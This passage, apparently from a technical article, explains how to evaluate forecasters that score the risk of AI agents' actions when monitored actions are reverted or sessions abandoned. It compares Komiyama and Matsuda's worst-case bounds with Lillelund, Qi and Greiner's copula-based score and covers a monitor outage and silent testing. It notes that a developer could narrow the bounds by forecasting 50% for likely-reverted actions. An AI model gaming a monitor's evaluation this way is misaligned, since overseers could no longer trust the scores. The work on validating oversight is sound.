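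Only 8% of the actions are censored, yet the distance between the bounds is nearly twice the score that the company hopes to confirm.

A forecast of 50% adds 0.25 to the sum whatever happens, so censoring such a case creates no uncertainty about the score. A forecast of 99% adds 0.0001 if the harm occurs and 0.98 if it doesn't. Confident forecasts about reverted actions are therefore the hardest to validate, and they also most clearly justify a reversal. A developer could narrow the bounds by forecasting 50% for every action that staff are likely to revert, so narrow bounds don't show that a forecaster is good.

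Confident forecasts of safety cause the same difficulty when users abandon sessions. In the extended fleet, users abandoned 900 low-score actions, each with a 1% forecast. These actions widen the bounds by 0.09 × 0.98 = 0.088, compared with 0.048 for the 800 reversals, and raise the upper bound to 0.151. Tracing a sample of the users can remove most of this extra width with little effort.

Many studies report the integrated Brier score, which averages the score over a period. Komiyama and Matsuda note that averaging the daily upper bounds can give too wide a bound, because the worst outcome for the forecaster may be "harmed" on early days and "unharmed" on later ones, and a real action can't go back to being unharmed. Their method instead gives each censored action a single harm time. The worst case is then always harm immediately after censoring or no harm by the end of the period.

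### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose a rival forecaster also gives low-score actions a 1% risk but gives high-score actions 35% instead of 20%. Its bounds, 0.022 and 0.046, lie inside the first forecaster's. Subtracting one pair of bounds from the other suggests that the first forecaster could be anywhere from 0.031 better to 0.041 worse.

This range is too wide because it allows a reverted action to count as harmful when scoring one forecaster and harmless when scoring the other. Komiyama and Matsuda require each action to have the same outcome for both. The first forecaster could then be better by at most 0.007 or worse by at most 0.017, a range one third as wide. Either forecaster could still be the better one. The rival is better if more than 27.5% of all 1,000 high-score actions would have caused harm. That threshold is halfway between the two forecasts, and passing it would require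 about 29% of the reverted actions to be harmful.

Komiyama and Matsuda tested the method on three real datasets, comparing a Cox model, a random survival forest (an average of many decision trees) and DeepSurv (a neural network version of the Cox model) on each. They used separate validation data to pick a candidate for best model, which was DeepSurv every time, and then tested whether it would beat the other two under every possible outcome for the censored cases.

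| Event | Cases | Censored before the end of the period | DeepSurv's IPCW score | Bounds on its score | Shown to be best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a full-time job within 26 weeks | 3,343 | 56.3% | 0.154 | 0.139–0.290 | No |
| Cancelling a music subscription within a year | 50,000 | 22.4% | 0.107 | 0.095–0.165 | No |
| Repaying a mortgage early within 60 months | 36,115 | 0.4% | 0.151 | 0.151–0.152 | Yes |

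Even the ordinary weighted analysis barely separated the models on the job data. On the music data, it found clear differences between all three pairs of models, but none of these differences held in the worst case. The ranking may still be right, because follow-up of the music customers ended on the same calendar date for everybody. This makes independent censoring fairly plausible, and the bounds don't take it into account. There is no similar reason to assume independent censoring when an agent's actions are reversed.

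In one of Komiyama and Matsuda's simulations where the assumption fails, with 1,000 cases and 30% of them censored, the ordinary 95% interval for the weighted score contained the true score in only 12% of samples. The average error was about the same with 250 cases as with 1,000. These intervals used single-curve weights, so good weights based on suspicion scores might do better. Komiyama and Matsuda recommend reporting the bounds alongside the weighted estimate, which seems right, since either alone can easily mislead.

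### A score based on copulas

In *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025) aim for a single number instead of a range. They assume a copula, a formula for how strongly harm and censoring depend on each other, and use it to estimate the survival curve. They then replace each censored case's unknown event time with the curve's average event time for cases that last at least until that case was censored. They give less weight to cases censored early, because the imputed times for those cases are more uncertain.

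To test the score, they needed data with known outcomes, so they fitted models to 12 real datasets and drew new event and censoring times from those models. In some versions, they hid characteristics that affected both times. On average, the new score was 12% to 16% closer to the true Brier score than the weighted score was. When no characteristics were hidden, the new score's average error was 0.089, compared with 0.101 for the weighted score.

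The new score was often worse at choosing between models. Lillelund and colleagues checked how often each score recovered at least two of the three best models out of five. On data based on hospital records, the single-curve weights did so in 33 of 40 runs and the new score in 13. The result was the same on data about employees leaving a company. The smaller average error may therefore not help a developer choose the better of two forecasters.

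Komiyama and Matsuda criticise the score for measuring accuracy against imputed times instead of real ones, and for requiring a copula that the data can't identify. Lillelund and colleagues accept the second criticism and recommend trying several copulas. They suggest choosing the main copula by how well it fits, but as with other copula models, the fit also depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

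The score is especially unsuitable for rare harms. Its formula gives a harmed action full weight and a censored action a weight equal to the estimated share of actions harmed by the time its follow-up ended. For the 800 actions reverted on day 1, that share is zero, so they don't count. The 9,070 actions still unharmed on day 90 are also censored, and if the analyst assumes independence, they get a weight of 1.4% each. The 130 harmed actions then carry half the total weight, and the fleet's score is about 0.44, seven times the highest possible value.

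Dropping these weights doesn't help much. Since most actions never cause harm, the average time to harm is far beyond day 90, so the method would count every reverted action as harmless. The score would be 0.015, the best the forecaster could have.

### What a developer can still claim

A developer can make the well-supported claim that, among actions that stayed in place, 1% of those with a 1% forecast caused harm, as did 20% of those with a 20% forecast (95% interval about 15% to 26%). The claim should specify the oversight under which staff left those actions in place, because different reviewers might leave riskier ones.

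Any claim about all high-score actions needs evidence from actions that staff would normally have reverted. During the five-day monitor outage described earlier, 12 of the 50 high-score actions (24%) caused harm. The interval runs from about 13% to 38%, so this rate is consistent with both a forecast of 20% and the rival's 35%.

Some comparisons need much less evidence. For example, the forecaster is better than assigning every action the same 2.9% risk if more than about 8% of the reverted actions would have caused harm. The estimate from the outage data was 25%, with a lower limit of 11%, so the developer can reasonably claim this improvement without knowing the forecaster's exact score. If the developer also reports the 8% threshold, a customer who doubts the outage data can judge the claim using other evidence.

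A new forecaster is easier to test before anyone acts on its forecasts. The company can run it silently beside the old monitor and record what it predicts. The old monitor will still trigger reversals, but when the two disagree about an action that stays in place, the company can compare the new forecast with the outcome. If the new system gives a 30% risk to each of 100 actions that the old one scored low, all 100 will normally remain under observation, and about 30 should cause harm if the forecasts are accurate. The company should collect this evidence before the new system starts triggering reversals, because it won't be able to afterward, and should keep the recorded forecasts unaltered.

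To have a good chance of showing whether the 20% or the 35% forecast is closer, the company would have to leave more than 200 randomly chosen high-score actions in place. If the 20% forecast is right, that means allowing more than 40 harms.
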